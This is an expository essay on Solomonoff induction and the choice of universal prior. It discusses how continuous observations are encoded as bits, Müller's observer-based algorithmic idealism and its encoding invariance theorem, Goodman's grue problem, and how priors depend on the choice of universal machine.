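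### Cuts that almost never cause trouble

Another repair accepts that some temperatures have no usable encoding but gives them probability zero. Ordinary binary digits work this way for numbers between 0 and 1. Fractions whose denominator is a power of two have two expansions (one half is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…), but an algorithm can find the digits of every other number from approximations. If the number is uniformly distributed, these fractions have total probability zero.

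Binary digits are considered a poor way to represent real numbers in the theory of computation, because no algorithm can use them even to multiply by three. If the input begins 0.010101…, the result is close to 1, and while the pattern continues, the algorithm cannot determine whether the output should begin with 0.111 or 1.000. Hoyrup and Rojas point out that this problem matters much less in probability theory, where inputs that almost never occur can be ignored.

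Whether one can ignore the endless wait at a cut depends on the measure. Suppose a thermostat holds the room at exactly 20 degrees half the time. A cut at 20 then causes an endless wait with probability one half. An algorithm that can compute the measure can find a better place to cut. It divides the range from 20 to 21 degrees into more than ten separate intervals and searches for one with a probability below 1/10. There must be one, since the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Inside that interval it finds a smaller one with a probability below 1/100, and so on. The intervals close in on a single temperature, which has probability zero.

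Hoyrup and Rojas carry out this idea in any complete space that has a distance between points, a computable probability measure, and a countable list of reference points. The reference points must come arbitrarily close to every other point, and an algorithm must be able to compute the distances between them. Hoyrup and Rojas draw balls around each reference point, choosing the radii so that the surface of every ball has probability zero. Bit i is 1 if the observed point lies inside ball i and 0 if it lies outside. Together, the bits identify the point, because there are arbitrarily small balls around every point. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that every computable probability space has a binary representation of this kind. An algorithm can convert points to bits with probability one, and can also convert the bits back.

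Hoyrup and Rojas call a set almost decidable if an algorithm can decide whether a point belongs to it, except on a set of probability zero that contains no ball. *Effective recurrence for computable measure-preserving transformations* (2026) uses the same notion and notes that balls with rational radii may not be almost decidable. For example, people tend to set thermostats to round numbers, so a boundary at a round temperature can have positive probability.

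### A measure before the encoding

This construction seems circular as a basis for a prior. The universal prior was supposed to supply probabilities before any observation, but this construction requires a probability measure before it can produce the first bit. Hoyrup and Rojas use a description of the measure to choose the radii, and they call the measure's computability "a crucial hypothesis". Even two descriptions of the same measure can lead to different radii. The construction is not circular for their own purpose, which is to define randomness relative to a known measure.

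An encoding that depends on the measure can also contain everything there is to learn. If no single temperature has positive probability, we can cut the range at the median, then cut each half at its own median, and so on. Every bit is then 1 with probability one half, whatever the original distribution. *Randomness on Computable Probability Spaces* (2009) proves more generally that every computable probability space in which no single point has positive probability is equivalent to the interval from 0 to 1 with the uniform measure, where the binary digits of a point are fair coin flips. This result covers whole histories of temperatures as well as single readings. Someone who already knew the right measure for the weather could therefore encode it as coin flips, and Solomonoff induction would find no pattern in the bits because the encoding would already contain all of it.

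One could instead fix the cuts first and then ask which measures they suit. In *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, Gács divides a space into cells using a fixed list of functions. Each bit records whether one function is positive or negative at the observed point, and Gács leaves out the points where some function is zero. He suggests putting the most important bits first. For a container of gas, the first few bits might give the amount of gas in the left half, the next few the amounts in each quarter, and later ones the temperatures and finer detail.

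No such list suits every computable measure if an algorithm can calculate the cuts. For any computable cut point, there is a computable measure that gives probability 1 to exactly that temperature, and under that measure the test never ends. Probabilities can also jump at a fixed cut. Suppose a room is certain to be at 20 + 1/n degrees. The probability that it is above 20 is 1 for every n, but in the limit, when the room is at exactly 20, it is 0. Gács points out that this is why an algorithm that receives ever better approximations to a measure cannot in general compute the probability of a fixed cell. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) adds that a randomised machine can produce samples to any accuracy even if those probabilities aren't computable.

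An uncomputable cut point would suit every computable measure, because such a measure can give positive probability only to temperatures that an algorithm can calculate. The algorithm finds them by narrowing in on where the probability is concentrated. No algorithm could apply an uncomputable cut, because if one could, repeated halving would locate the cut point. But a metal strip might happen to bend and close a switch at such a temperature. If the temperature is uniformly distributed between 10 and 30 degrees and the strip switches at c, the probability of a 1 is (30 − c)/20, which is also uncomputable. The bits then don't come from a computable measure, so the main convergence theorem doesn't cover them.

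Gács also develops an idea of Levin's that avoids bits altogether. A randomness test for a measure gives high scores to outcomes that would be suspicious if that measure were the true one. A neutral measure is one under which no outcome scores above 1 on a universal test, so no observation could count as evidence against it. Gács suggests that it could serve as a prior. Neutral measures exist on every compact space, such as the temperatures from −50 to 60 degrees with both ends included. There is none on the whole numbers, because any distribution gives so little probability to very large numbers that some of them must look suspicious. Neutral measures do exist if a point at infinity is added, but Gács proves that, unlike M, none of them is lower semicomputable. Gács leaves open whether Solomonoff's method would predict better with a neutral measure.

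Of these options, the redundant code seems the best basis for a universal prior over temperatures. It needs no measure in advance and leaves no temperature out, and an algorithm can apply it. But the same temperature can produce different bits.

### Which events are the observations

All these methods assume that we know which quantity to cut into bits, and that assumption is the difficulty behind Wei Dai's question about qualia, the felt qualities of experience. For Carlsmith's camera robot, the quantity is easy to identify because the robot's designers chose the sensor and the file format. But Carlsmith adds that the robot might instead predict the output of an image classifier in its head, which is a different string from the stored colour values. A passing shadow changes thousands of colour values but may not change the label "fire truck".

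Nobody has chosen how to turn a human being's observations into bits. Chemical concentrations in the retina and the timing of nerve impulses are continuous quantities, so we could treat them like temperatures. We could instead use the discrete labels we give to objects, but something has to produce those labels. Lamport thinks perception probably consists of identifying an object as one of a discrete set, such as a chair, a table or a dog, from a continuous pattern of light. If so, a brain faces the same difficulty as a digital thermometer and may sometimes take a long time to decide which object it is seeing.

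Felt experience is harder to fit in. Carlsmith observes that the robot story leaves it out, and that people who think it important could use the physical events that accompany it instead. The predictions would then be less directly connected to whether one will see a big red fire truck today. We also can't use Hoyrup and Rojas's theorem to start from the experience itself, because the theorem requires a distance between any two points and a countable list of reference points, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two whole experiences.

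A common reply is that prediction needs only a sensor log of finite precision. Twelve bits per reading divide a 100-degree range into 4,096 steps of about 0.024 degrees, which is finer than most people would need. The log is a string of bits, so M applies to it, and if the log comes from a computable measure, M's predictions converge. This is correct as a claim about predicting the log.

How much anyone can predict still depends on the log. Suppose a quantity between 0 and 1 doubles every minute and drops its whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4 and then 0.8. A sensor that records only whether the quantity is at least one half produces the binary digits of the starting value, one per minute. If the starting value was uniformly distributed, these digits are fair coin flips, and nobody who sees only this log can predict them. A sensor that records the first twelve binary digits of the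 quantity each minute also shows what the first sensor will record over the next eleven minutes. M would predict as well as possible from either log, but it cannot recover the information the first sensor discarded.

The reply also doesn't settle which log contains a person's observations. We can define a universal prior over a record of someone's retina or over a record of the objects they recognise. Carlsmith does not count this among the most serious problems, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict a log that somebody has already chosen. But to work out what a person should expect to experience, we also need a rule connecting the log to the experience, and neither M nor the sensor provides one.

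## Observer states encoded as strings of bits

A theory that starts from the observer instead of a sensor doesn't need a rule connecting a sensor log to an experience. The physicist Markus Müller, who works on the foundations of quantum theory, gives the most developed theory of this kind in *Law without law* (2019). He assumes no external world. An observer is in one state now and will be in another next, and a version of the universal prior determines the chances of each possible next state.

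An observer state consists of everything the observer perceives and remembers at one moment, consciously or not. Müller suggests imagining a dump of all the information in a brain, down to the finest detail that affects how the brain works. The state of an insect at the edge of a table might contain nerve signals that indicate the edge, even if the insect is unaware of it. The insect would then have a high chance of moving into a state of falling. Müller regards this chance as objective, like the 50 per cent chance that a half-silvered mirror will reflect a photon, and not as a belief, since the insect may be unable to hold beliefs.

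In Solomonoff induction, a predictor uses the universal prior to forecast bits that come from some other source. Müller's theory instead treats the prior as the law that governs the bits, which have no other source.

### Two sets of postulates

Müller begins with the postulates that a finished theory should have. An observer is always in some observer state, and there is a computable one-to-one correspondence between these states and the finite bit strings. Some variant of algorithmic probability (another name for the universal prior) determines the chance of moving from any state x to any other state y. Only predictions that are the same for every universal machine count, and neither a world nor a law of physics plays a fundamental part.

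Müller cannot yet define the chance of moving from any state to any other. The universal prior applies to strings that only grow, so the postulates that Müller actually uses allow just two next states, x0 and x1. The chance of x1 is

P(1|x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

and the chance of x0 has M(x0) on top instead. Dividing by the sum normalises the prior, so that the two chances add up to one. With the toy machine, an observer in the state 0 would move to 00 with probability 17/26 and to 01 with probability 9/26. Anyone may choose the universal machine but must then keep to it. Otherwise, one could produce any series of predictions by changing machines after every bit.

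### Relabelling the states

The digits have no meaning by themselves. Müller treats the observer states as an unspecified countable set that includes an empty state. Every state has two continuations, each adding an answer to one more yes-or-no question. This resembles Johnston's process, except that the states already contain the answers, so nobody has to extract them from an experience. An encoding assigns the empty string to the empty state. If it assigns x to a state, it assigns x0 and x1 to that state's two continuations, in either order.

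Two encodings of the same states may differ in every digit. Let φ be the map that translates strings of one encoding into strings of the other. It is a bijection that maps the empty string to itself and sends x0 and x1 to φ(x)0 and φ(x)1, in either order. Both φ and its inverse must be computable. Bit inversion, which turns 1011 into 0100, meets all these conditions.

Müller's encoding invariance theorem concerns the set of all normalised universal priors, one for each universal machine. If we relabel every string by φ, individual priors may change, but the set stays the same.

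To prove this, let U be any universal machine, and let V be a machine that runs U and applies the inverse of φ to U's output. Because this inverse preserves prefixes, each new bit from U produces exactly one new bit from V. V therefore never revises its output, so it is a monotone machine.

V prints something beginning with x exactly when U prints something beginning with φ(x). With coin flips as input, V therefore gives x the same value that U gives φ(x). Normalising preserves this equality because φ sends the two one-bit extensions of x to the two one-bit extensions of φ(x), and the two pairs have the same total probability. The normalised prior of V is therefore the normalised prior of U relabelled by φ.

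V is also universal. For any monotone machine T, there is a machine that runs T and translates its output with φ, and U can imitate this machine after reading some prefix q. When V reads q, the copy of U inside it produces T's output translated by φ. V then reverses the translation, so it prints what T prints.

Relabelling a universal prior by φ therefore gives another universal prior. The same argument with the inverse of φ shows that every universal prior arises in this way, so relabelling leaves the set of universal priors unchanged.

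The lamp that is on for two days illustrates the theorem. With the toy machine, the probability was 17/32 if 0 stood for "on" and 1/32 if 1 did. A second toy machine that prints the opposite of every digit swaps these probabilities. Together, the two machines give the same pair, 17/32 and 1/32, under either encoding. The theorem extends this result to the set of all universal machines.

Every relabelling that the theorem allows keeps or inverts each digit according to the digits before it. The rule can be any computable one, but it cannot change the order of the questions. Suppose one observer asks about a lamp and then a door, and another asks in the opposite order. When the lamp is on, the first observer's record begins with 1, but the second's may begin with either digit. No prefix-preserving map translates one kind of record into the other. In Müller's theory, they are therefore different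 sets of states, not two encodings of the same states.

### The structure that the states must already have

The theorem requires a computable translation between encodings. Müller would like to say that each encoding is computable, but admits to having no idea what this means, because an encoding maps observer states to strings. A translation between two encodings maps strings to strings, so computability has its usual meaning there. Müller therefore assumes that observer states have a "computability structure", and that whatever this is, it makes the translation between any two acceptable encodings computable.

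The assumption determines which encodings belong together, but not which are acceptable. The observer described earlier reverses the answer about the lamp at minute k if program k eventually stops. This rule preserves prefixes and has an inverse, but no algorithm can carry it out. The plain and scrambled encodings therefore belong to different families. Algorithms can translate between any two encodings in the same family, and the theorem holds within each family. Only the computability structure could determine which family is right.

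Müller compares encodings to the coordinate systems of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. An event's coordinates mean nothing by themselves, and physicists may change them as long as the change is smooth. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), a written debate between Müller and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, uses the same comparison to support the view that a state gets its meaning from its computability relations to other states. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows how much the theory assumes. A bare set of points does not determine which coordinates are smooth, so physicists include that structure in the definition of spacetime. Müller likewise postulates a computable link between states and strings. This is legitimate, but it means Müller assumes the kind of link that Johnston's questions were meant to supply.

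### A set of priors instead of one

Inverting every bit generally changes an individual prior, so choosing one prior would mean favouring one encoding. Müller keeps the whole set of priors and counts as a prediction only what holds for every universal machine. According to results Müller cites, averaging over the machines cannot single out a correct prior either.

Müller defends this position with an imaginary conversation. A physicist who knows only Newton's mechanics, in which the present determines the future exactly, complains that quantum theory gives only probabilities. The physicist asks what it means for a photon to have a 50 per cent chance of passing through a mirror if ten photons out of ten might pass through. A quantum physicist can reply only that over many trials the fraction is very probably close to one half. This explains probability in terms of probability, but the claim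 still helps people bet well.

The quantum physicist then meets a Gambler whose theory gives an infinite set of probability distributions, and makes the same complaint about it. The Gambler replies that nature may lack the structure to determine the probabilities, just as it lacks the structure to determine where the photon goes. Müller calls Newton's mechanics level-0 indeterministic, quantum theory level-1 and the Gambler's theory level-2. The Gambler adds that people already bet this way, starting with some prior and updating it. Even the 50 per cent probability for the photon depends on believing that the mirror is half-silvered and that one trial is like another.

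The set determines little about a finite record. For any record x and any universal machine U, we can build a machine V that reads up to ten digits of input. If V reads a 1, it prints x1 and then stops. If all ten digits are 0s, it behaves like U on the rest of the input. V is universal because it can run any program for U with ten 0s in front. But coin flips produce ten 0s in a row with probability 1/1024, so V's prior gives a 1 after x a probability of at least 1023/1024. Another universal machine, which prints x0 instead, gives a 0 after x the same minimum probability.

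Universal machines therefore give conflicting predictions for the next bit after every finite record, however long. They all give every finite record a nonzero probability, but that rules nothing out. This weakens the Gambler's comparison with quantum theory. A fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row, but the probability is about 10^(−30), so such a run is strong evidence that the coin is not fair. No finite record can be evidence against the whole set of universal priors in this way, because some prior in the set makes that record almost certain.

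The same difficulty affects one of Müller's main applications, the problem of Boltzmann brains. A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance from random fluctuations, with false memories of an ordinary life. Some cosmological models contain far more of these than ordinary brains. Müller concludes that an observer should still expect the next hundred bits, say, to describe ordinary experience and not a sudden disintegration. But for any particular observer state, we can build a universal machine that makes the disintegration almost certain, by having V print that state followed by a hundred bits that describe it disintegrating. For a given machine, Müller's conclusion may hold for all sufficiently long records of a suitable kind, but no length is sufficient for every machine.

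McQueen and Müller accept that the theory is about long records and does not quite provide concrete numbers. They compare it to calculations in physics that are valid only when some quantity is small, although nobody has defined how small. They also point out that agreement within constant factors is a stronger relation than it may seem, because the ratio between the probabilities given by two universal priors never passes a fixed limit. By contrast, a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time looks much like a fair one, but it makes a run of 1,000 heads about 400 million times as likely.

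We can again draw definite conclusions about finite records if we admit only machines that can simulate one another using prefixes of at most 100 bits. Their values of M then differ by a factor of at most 2^100, and M(xy)/M(x), the probability of a continuation y after x, differs by a factor of at most 2^200. If one machine assigns y a probability of 2^(−1000) after x, no other admitted machine assigns it more than 2^(−800). Müller's postulates do not include such a restriction, and defending one would be part of the general dispute over which machine to choose.

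### Regularities that persist

Some statements about the long run hold for every universal machine. Müller's simplest example uses a computable test, an algorithm that outputs yes or no for any finite string. The test is sustainable if it outputs yes for the empty string and if every string that gets a yes has at least one continuation that also gets a yes. Suppose a sustainable test has output yes for each of an observer's first n states. Müller proves that the probability of a no at the next state tends to zero as n grows, and that the sum of these probabilities over all n is finite.

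The proof uses an algorithm that builds an infinite sequence by repeatedly adding a bit that keeps the test's answer at yes. This sequence is computable, so by dominance the prior gives each of its opening strings a probability of at least some fixed positive number c. The probability of n yeses in a row is therefore at least c, however large n is. That probability is the product, over the n steps, of the probability of a yes given that all earlier answers were yes. Since the product never falls below c, the factors must approach 1, and the amounts by which they fall short of 1 add up to at most ln(1/c). If c is 2^(−100), this bound is about 69.

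A string passes one of Müller's tests if at least 90 per cent of its digits are 1s. A string shorter than ten digits also passes if it can be extended to a ten-digit string that passes. So 110 passes, because 1101111111 does, but 00 fails. Adding a 1 never lowers the percentage, so the test is sustainable. If an observer's states have passed for long enough, its later states will probably pass too. However, the theorem does not make it likely that the states pass in the first place, and the time required depends on the machine.

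The test must also be computable in the chosen encoding. "The lamp is on" is a computable test if 1 always stands for "on", but not if the observer flips some of the bits depending on which programs halt.

### Green, grue and the choice of encoding

Müller admits that the theorem establishes less than it seems to, because too many tests qualify. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later.

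In Müller's version, a string passes the first test if its last digit is 1. The second test is the same for strings of up to N digits, where N is a very large number with no short description, but longer strings must end in 0. Both tests are computable and sustainable. An observer who has seen only 1s, and no more than N of them, has always passed both. After exactly N digits, the next digit must be 1 to pass the first test and 0 to pass the second.

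Müller replies that the theorem applies only in the limit and that the simpler regularity becomes established sooner. The bound on the total probability of exceptions grows with the length of the test's description, and the rival regularity also needs a description of N. The rival would become established only well after N, and only if the digits had switched. After a string of n 1s, the probability that M assigns to a 0 coming next is about 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n. A switch after exactly a billion digits is therefore more probable than a switch after a typical number of similar size.

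This reply works for a machine that was not built around N, but Müller's encoding theorem shows that it cannot work for the whole set of priors. A relabelling that keeps the first N digits and inverts all later ones is computable and preserves prefixes, so it leaves the set of priors unchanged, but it turns the plain test into its rival. If one universal prior assigns probability 0.99 to another 1 after N 1s, some other universal prior therefore assigns probability 0.99 to a 0 there. Müller cites Goodman's problem as a reason why no machine can be the correct one, and this symmetry supports that view.

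No machine can favour the switch very often, though. If a machine's prior gives an endless row of 1s a probability of at least 2^(−100), then the probabilities it gives to a 0 at each point, after only 1s so far, add up to no more than about 69. Such a prior can therefore make a 0 at least as likely as a 1 on at most 138 occasions in the infinite row, though this bound does not identify which ones.

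Müller also wants to explain why observers find laws and not just separate regularities. The main convergence theorem does not apply directly, because the bits now come from the prior itself, which is not a computable measure, so Müller proves a counterpart. For any computable measure μ, the observer's chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). This is because μ gives probability 1 to the sequences on which this happens, so by dominance the prior gives them at least 2^(−K(μ)). To an observer on such a sequence, it will seem as if there were an external world with a computable law. For a law with a 100-bit description, however, the guaranteed probability is only about 10^(−30), and Müller does not know whether the chances converge to some computable measure or other with probability 1.

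### Forgetting and finite states

In the postulates that Müller uses, each state's string begins with the string of every earlier state, so observers can never forget anything. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) calls this unrealistic for humans and also unmotivated, since it comes only from how researchers have developed algorithmic information theory. It is hard to repair because, if a machine could erase its output, strings could appear on the tape and later disappear, and there would be no single natural way to define the probability that the output begins with x. Müller suspects that a theory with forgetting will need observer states with more structure than bit strings.

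An earlier essay, *Mind before matter* (Müller, 2018), avoids part of the problem. Müller postulates that an observer passes through a list of states and that the chance of the next state depends on the whole list. A later state can then lack information that an earlier one contained. But the chances still depend on states the observer has forgotten, and Müller describes it as an open problem to formulate a version in which they depend only on the present state.

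Müller also assumes that a finite amount of classical information is enough to describe an observer. Biological processes may be continuous or involve quantum effects, but Müller's intuition is that a mind could not function reliably if it depended on very fine details. Müller acknowledges that this is disputed and cites a proposal that quantum states are central to consciousness.

Even if the assumption is true, it does not determine how to divide a brain's continuous quantities into discrete states. Müller asks how detailed a brain scan should be and where the brain's boundary lies, and replies that the theory does not need the answers. The encoding theorem does not justify this reply, because a coarse scan may give the same string for two states that a fine scan separates, and then no one-to-one relabelling connects the two scans. A weaker defence works when the coarse record is like every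 second bit of the fine one, since the coarse record then has its own universal prior.

### From one model to a framework

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller presents the theory of bit strings as a preliminary "bit model" within a broader framework. The framework postulates that an observer's present state, now called a self state, determines everything there is to say about the observer's past and future, and that a universal method of induction determines how likely each next state is. These postulates leave open what the states are and whether the likelihoods form a single probability distribution, a set of them or something else.

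Müller compares this to the astrophysicist Karl Friedrich Zöllner's work in 1872. Zöllner suggested that space might be curved, which would allow a finite universe without an edge and so explain why the night sky is dark. He had the right kind of mathematics long before general relativity, which requires curved spacetime. Similarly, the framework might survive even if the bit model fails. But the proofs of encoding invariance and the persistence of regularities apply to the bit model, and any replacement would need its own proofs.

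In the August 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I*, Sienicki (2024) concedes that the original version sometimes treated proposed solutions as established results. He now distinguishes general postulates, theorems about particular models, predictions that the framework suggests, and philosophical conclusions that go beyond the mathematics. Under this division, encoding invariance is a theorem about the bit model, but the computability structure behind it is a postulate. Sienicki leaves open whether predictions that are stable across universal machines will be sharp enough in richer models.

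McQueen also objects that the probabilities are not well defined because it is unclear what they are probabilities of. This objection would remain even if someone could calculate a single value for every transition. If selves are basic things that move from state to state, there must be a definite number of them, which Müller's account of Boltzmann brains denies. If selves are only patterns among states, something has to tie the states together. Bit strings have no position in space or time that could do this, and every possible continuation has a probability above zero.

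Müller replies that the theory takes "what will happen to me next?" as a basic question and does not need a concept of a self. Quantum theory in its practical form also leaves "measurement" undefined and still predicts the results of experiments. But McQueen and Müller agree that this comparison is limited. Physicists can test quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment many times and counting the results, whereas outsiders cannot in general do this for the chances of what a single observer will experience next.

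## Two observers who choose different universal machines

Müller keeps the whole set of universal priors because there is no reason to prefer one machine over the others. Anyone who wants a single probability for the next bit still has to pick a machine, and another observer with the same record may pick a different one.

In the toy machine with four programs, the code for endless zeros is 0 and the code for 0101… is 10. Suppose a second observer swaps these two codes and changes nothing else. This observer gives endless zeros weight 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the alternating sequence weight 1/2 instead of 1/4. The table gives each observer's normalised probability that the next bit is 0.

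| Record so far | Original codes | Swapped codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17/26 (0.65) | 9/26 (0.35) |
| 01 | 17/18 (0.94) | 33/34 (0.97) |
| 0101 | 65/66 (0.985) | 129/130 (0.992) |

After both observers see a single 0, one expects another 0 and the other expects a 1, although neither has miscalculated. Three bits later, they nearly agree. The swap changes each program's weight by at most a factor of two, so neither observer's prior for any string is more than twice the other's. Their total log loss on any sequence therefore differs by at most one bit.

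### The invariance theorem

The same reasoning works for real universal machines. Let U and V be two of them, and let q be a prefix of c digits after which U imitates V. If V prints something beginning with x after reading p, then U does so after reading q followed by p. Coin flips produce this longer input with 2^(−c) times the probability of p. Adding up over all the minimal programs for x shows that U's prior for x is at least 2^(−c) times V's. V can also imitate U, after a prefix of d digits, say. Therefore

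2^(−c) ≤ M_U(x)/M_V(x) ≤ 2^d for every string x.

This is a form of the invariance theorem, which more often appears as a statement about the lengths of shortest programs.

Suppose that U needs a prefix of 1,000 bits to imitate V, which is only as long as 125 characters of ordinary text. Then, whatever the source of the record, the total log loss of the observer who uses U is at most 1,000 bits above that of the observer who uses V. An observer who guesses blindly at 1,000 bits falls behind by this much if the other predicts them all with certainty. Over a billion predictions, a gap of 1,000 bits averages a millionth of a bit per prediction. But over a record of 1,000 bits or fewer, the theorem does not rule out that the first observer learns nothing while the second predicts perfectly.

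The two prefixes can have very different lengths. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, imagines tossing a coin a million times to get a string s. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its first input digit is 0, and otherwise runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the input. This machine gives s a probability of at least one half. It can imitate the ordinary machine with a one-digit prefix, but the ordinary machine needs a prefix of about a million digits to imitate it, because that prefix has to contain s.

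### What two fixed machines guarantee

If the bits come from a computable measure μ, both observers' predictions converge to μ's with probability one, and so to each other's. The choice of machine affects only the bound on the total error. If μ has a description of 100 bits on V, and therefore one of at most 1,100 bits on U, the bound on the total squared error rises from about 35 for V to about 380 for U. The observer who uses U might then be off by more than 0.1 on about 38,000 predictions, compared with 3,500 for the observer who uses V.

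The two observers eventually agree about much more than the next bit. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. They considered two probability measures, where every event with positive probability under the first also has positive probability under the second. They showed that, as data come in, the largest difference between the two measures' probabilities for any event, including events in the distant future, shrinks to zero with probability one under the first measure. A normalised universal prior dominates μ, so the theorem applies with μ as the first measure and either observer's prior as the second.

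These guarantees hold only if we fix both machines before the record grows. If we fix the record first, we can build a machine to predict any finite continuation, such as the disintegration of a Boltzmann brain. Rathmanner and Hutter grant this for short records. Sterkenburg writes that the ratio between the probabilities two universal priors give a particular sequence can be "literally anything" if we choose the machines after seeing the sequence.

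Even two fixed priors whose ratio is bounded can disagree forever on some sequences. Suppose that at every odd step one prior gives 2/3 to the bit that occurs and the other gives 1/3, and that at every even step they swap. The ratio of their probabilities for the whole record alternately doubles and halves, staying between 1 and 2. Sterkenburg reports a proof that for every pair of universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions fail to converge. Every computable measure gives these sequences a total probability of zero, so no algorithm can generate one. Whether an observer should worry about them therefore depends on whether the world might produce bits that no computable measure describes.

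### Choosing a machine and choosing weights

Defining the prior as a mixture, which uses only hypotheses and their weights, does not avoid the choice of machine. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* proves that this definition and the one based on machines give exactly the same class of priors, apart from the value for the empty string. One half of the proof is the grouping of programs by prefix that gave M its mixture form.

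The other half turns a list of weights into a machine. The weights must be positive, add up to no more than 1, and be numbers that an algorithm can approach from below. The proof splits each weight into powers of one half and gives each piece a code of the matching length. A hypothesis with weight 3/8, which is 1/4 + 1/8, gets a two-digit code and a three-digit code. A standard theorem guarantees that the codes can be chosen so that none is the beginning of another. Sterkenburg noticed that the resulting machine might not be universal, because several machines can generate the same semimeasure and the list might omit some of them. He also supplied a repair, and with it, choosing a machine amounts to choosing a weight for every hypothesis.

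Marcus Hutter has argued that the weights 2^(−K(ν)) are the best choice, essentially because no other permissible weights exceed them by more than a constant factor. Sterkenburg shows that every universal prior can be written with weights that have this property, so the property does not single out any one prior. Every universal prior is a mixture of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and one of these is itself the mixture with Hutter's weights. We can redistribute the weight of that semimeasure among all the semimeasures in the proportions Hutter recommends. The prior stays the same, but its new weights have the property.

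The fair coin is not essential either, because many other computable measures can replace it. This bears on Solomonoff's defence of the definition, which was that we have no reason to prefer one input to another of the same length, and that simpler hypotheses, which have shorter descriptions, are more likely. If the coin lands 1 nine times out of ten, an input of twenty-one 1s has a probability of about 0.109, while the input 0 has a probability of only 0.1, so the longer input is more probable. Yet the class of priors is the same as with a fair coin. Sterkenburg concludes that the equal treatment of inputs of the same length and the preference for short ones come from one way of writing the definition, and do not characterise the priors themselves. The convergence theorem needs dominance, which every prior in the class has.

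Some priors that provide dominance lie outside the class. A universal prior must assign some probability to the record stopping after any given string x, because a short program can run any other program and stop once that program has printed as many bits as x has. One example of a prior outside the class starts from a universal prior, changes the probabilities of the strings 0 and 1 to one half each, and halves the probability of every longer string. The new prior is lower semicomputable and dominates everything that the old one did, with half the fraction. But it assigns zero probability to the record stopping before the first bit, so no universal machine generates it.

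Sterkenburg points out that such a prior can match a fair coin exactly up to any finite length. An observer could therefore give each of the first billion bits a probability of one half, whatever came before it, and still have a dominating prior to which the convergence theorem applies. If we require only dominance, we have even more priors to choose from than the universal machines generate.

### Averaging over every machine

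Two observers who cannot agree on a machine might agree to average the priors from all of them. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies such averages, using a set of weights, called a hyperprior, that gives every universal machine a positive weight. Young proves that the averages form exactly the same class as the original priors.

An average of universal priors is a universal prior because it is again a mixture of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The more surprising half of the theorem is that every universal prior, however strange, is also an average over all the universal machines. To see this, let P be any universal prior and A any such average. P is a mixture that includes A, with some positive weight. Choose a positive number δ smaller than this weight, remove δ · A from P, and rescale what remains so that it is a universal prior P′. Then

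P = (1 − δ) · P′ + δ · A.

The right-hand side is an average over all the universal machines that gives nearly all the weight to a machine for P′. So the prior of Müller's machine that favours a random million-bit string is also such an average. Observers who agree to average can therefore still have different priors unless they also agree on the hyperprior. Young accepts that the results depend on the hyperprior, just as Solomonoff induction depends on the machine. Changing the list of machines doesn't help either. No algorithm can list exactly the universal ones, but Young proves that adding others to the list leaves the class of averages unchanged.

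Unlike a single machine, a hyperprior can learn from a collection of separate sequences. Machines that predicted the earlier sequences well gain weight for the later ones. The regret bound for mixtures covers the whole collection, so the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more in total than a machine with an initial weight of 2^(−1000). Over a million sequences, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per sequence.

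### Long prior knowledge

Rathmanner and Hutter also use earlier data to reduce the dependence on the machine. They propose putting everything already known, perhaps all of science, in a string y and predicting the continuation of y followed by x. Even when x is short, the combined string is long, so the choice of machine should hardly matter.

A record of earlier observations can help a lot when a source repeats one complicated image whose shortest description has about a million bits. Before the first copy, the bound on the total error is proportional to a million. After one copy, a description of the source needs only an instruction to repeat what has already appeared, so the bound on the remaining errors falls to a constant.

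That constant still depends on the machine. The remedy should work well for two machines that are fixed in advance and not too different, because the observers will have made most of their avoidable errors on y. But it gives no reason to reject a machine designed afterwards with all of y and a false continuation built in. As in Goodman's problem, everything known today also fits a rule that changes tomorrow, and some universal machines have a short code for that rule.

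### Natural machines

Most people would call such a machine contrived. Neth contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones and uses Python to show the appeal of the distinction. A Python program that prints endless zeros takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then endless ones needs a counter and several more lines. However, another language could have a single basic instruction for the second pattern, which would make that pattern the simpler one. Calling Python natural and the other language gruesome does not explain why patterns that are short in Python should be more common in nature.

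Rathmanner and Hutter regard finding a natural machine as equivalent to finding a natural encoding, and admit that the core of the problem remains. If we allow only groups of machines that can imitate one another with prefixes of at most 100 bits, Müller's contrived machine cannot be in the same group as the ordinary one. But if we relabel the outputs of every machine in a group by the same computable, prefix-preserving rule, the relabelled machines can imitate one another with the same prefixes as before. They form a rival group that also meets the requirement, so the requirement gives us no reason to prefer either group.

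There may still be good reasons to prefer one group. Sterkenburg remarks that such reasons would have to come from outside the theory, which justifies all the universal priors equally. He adds that they look very much like arguments for a particular inductive bias, an assumption about which patterns to expect.

### The universe as the machine

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using physics to settle the choice of universal machine. The paper defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it, for example as a series of photons whose frequencies stand for the symbols. A machine of volume V gets a prior weight proportional to e^(−λV), where λ is a positive number, and the probability of a message comes from adding up the weights of the machines that emit it. All observers should get the same prior because they live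 in the same universe.

Several choices remain. Özkural suggests that λ = 1 is unbiased but that a smaller value may be better for physical reasons. A machine ten units larger than another has about 1/22,000 of the other's weight when λ is 1, but more than a third when λ is 0.1. Özkural also offers six further measures of complexity, based on energy and on action (energy multiplied by time), without settling on one. Someone must also decide which photon frequency stands for which symbol.

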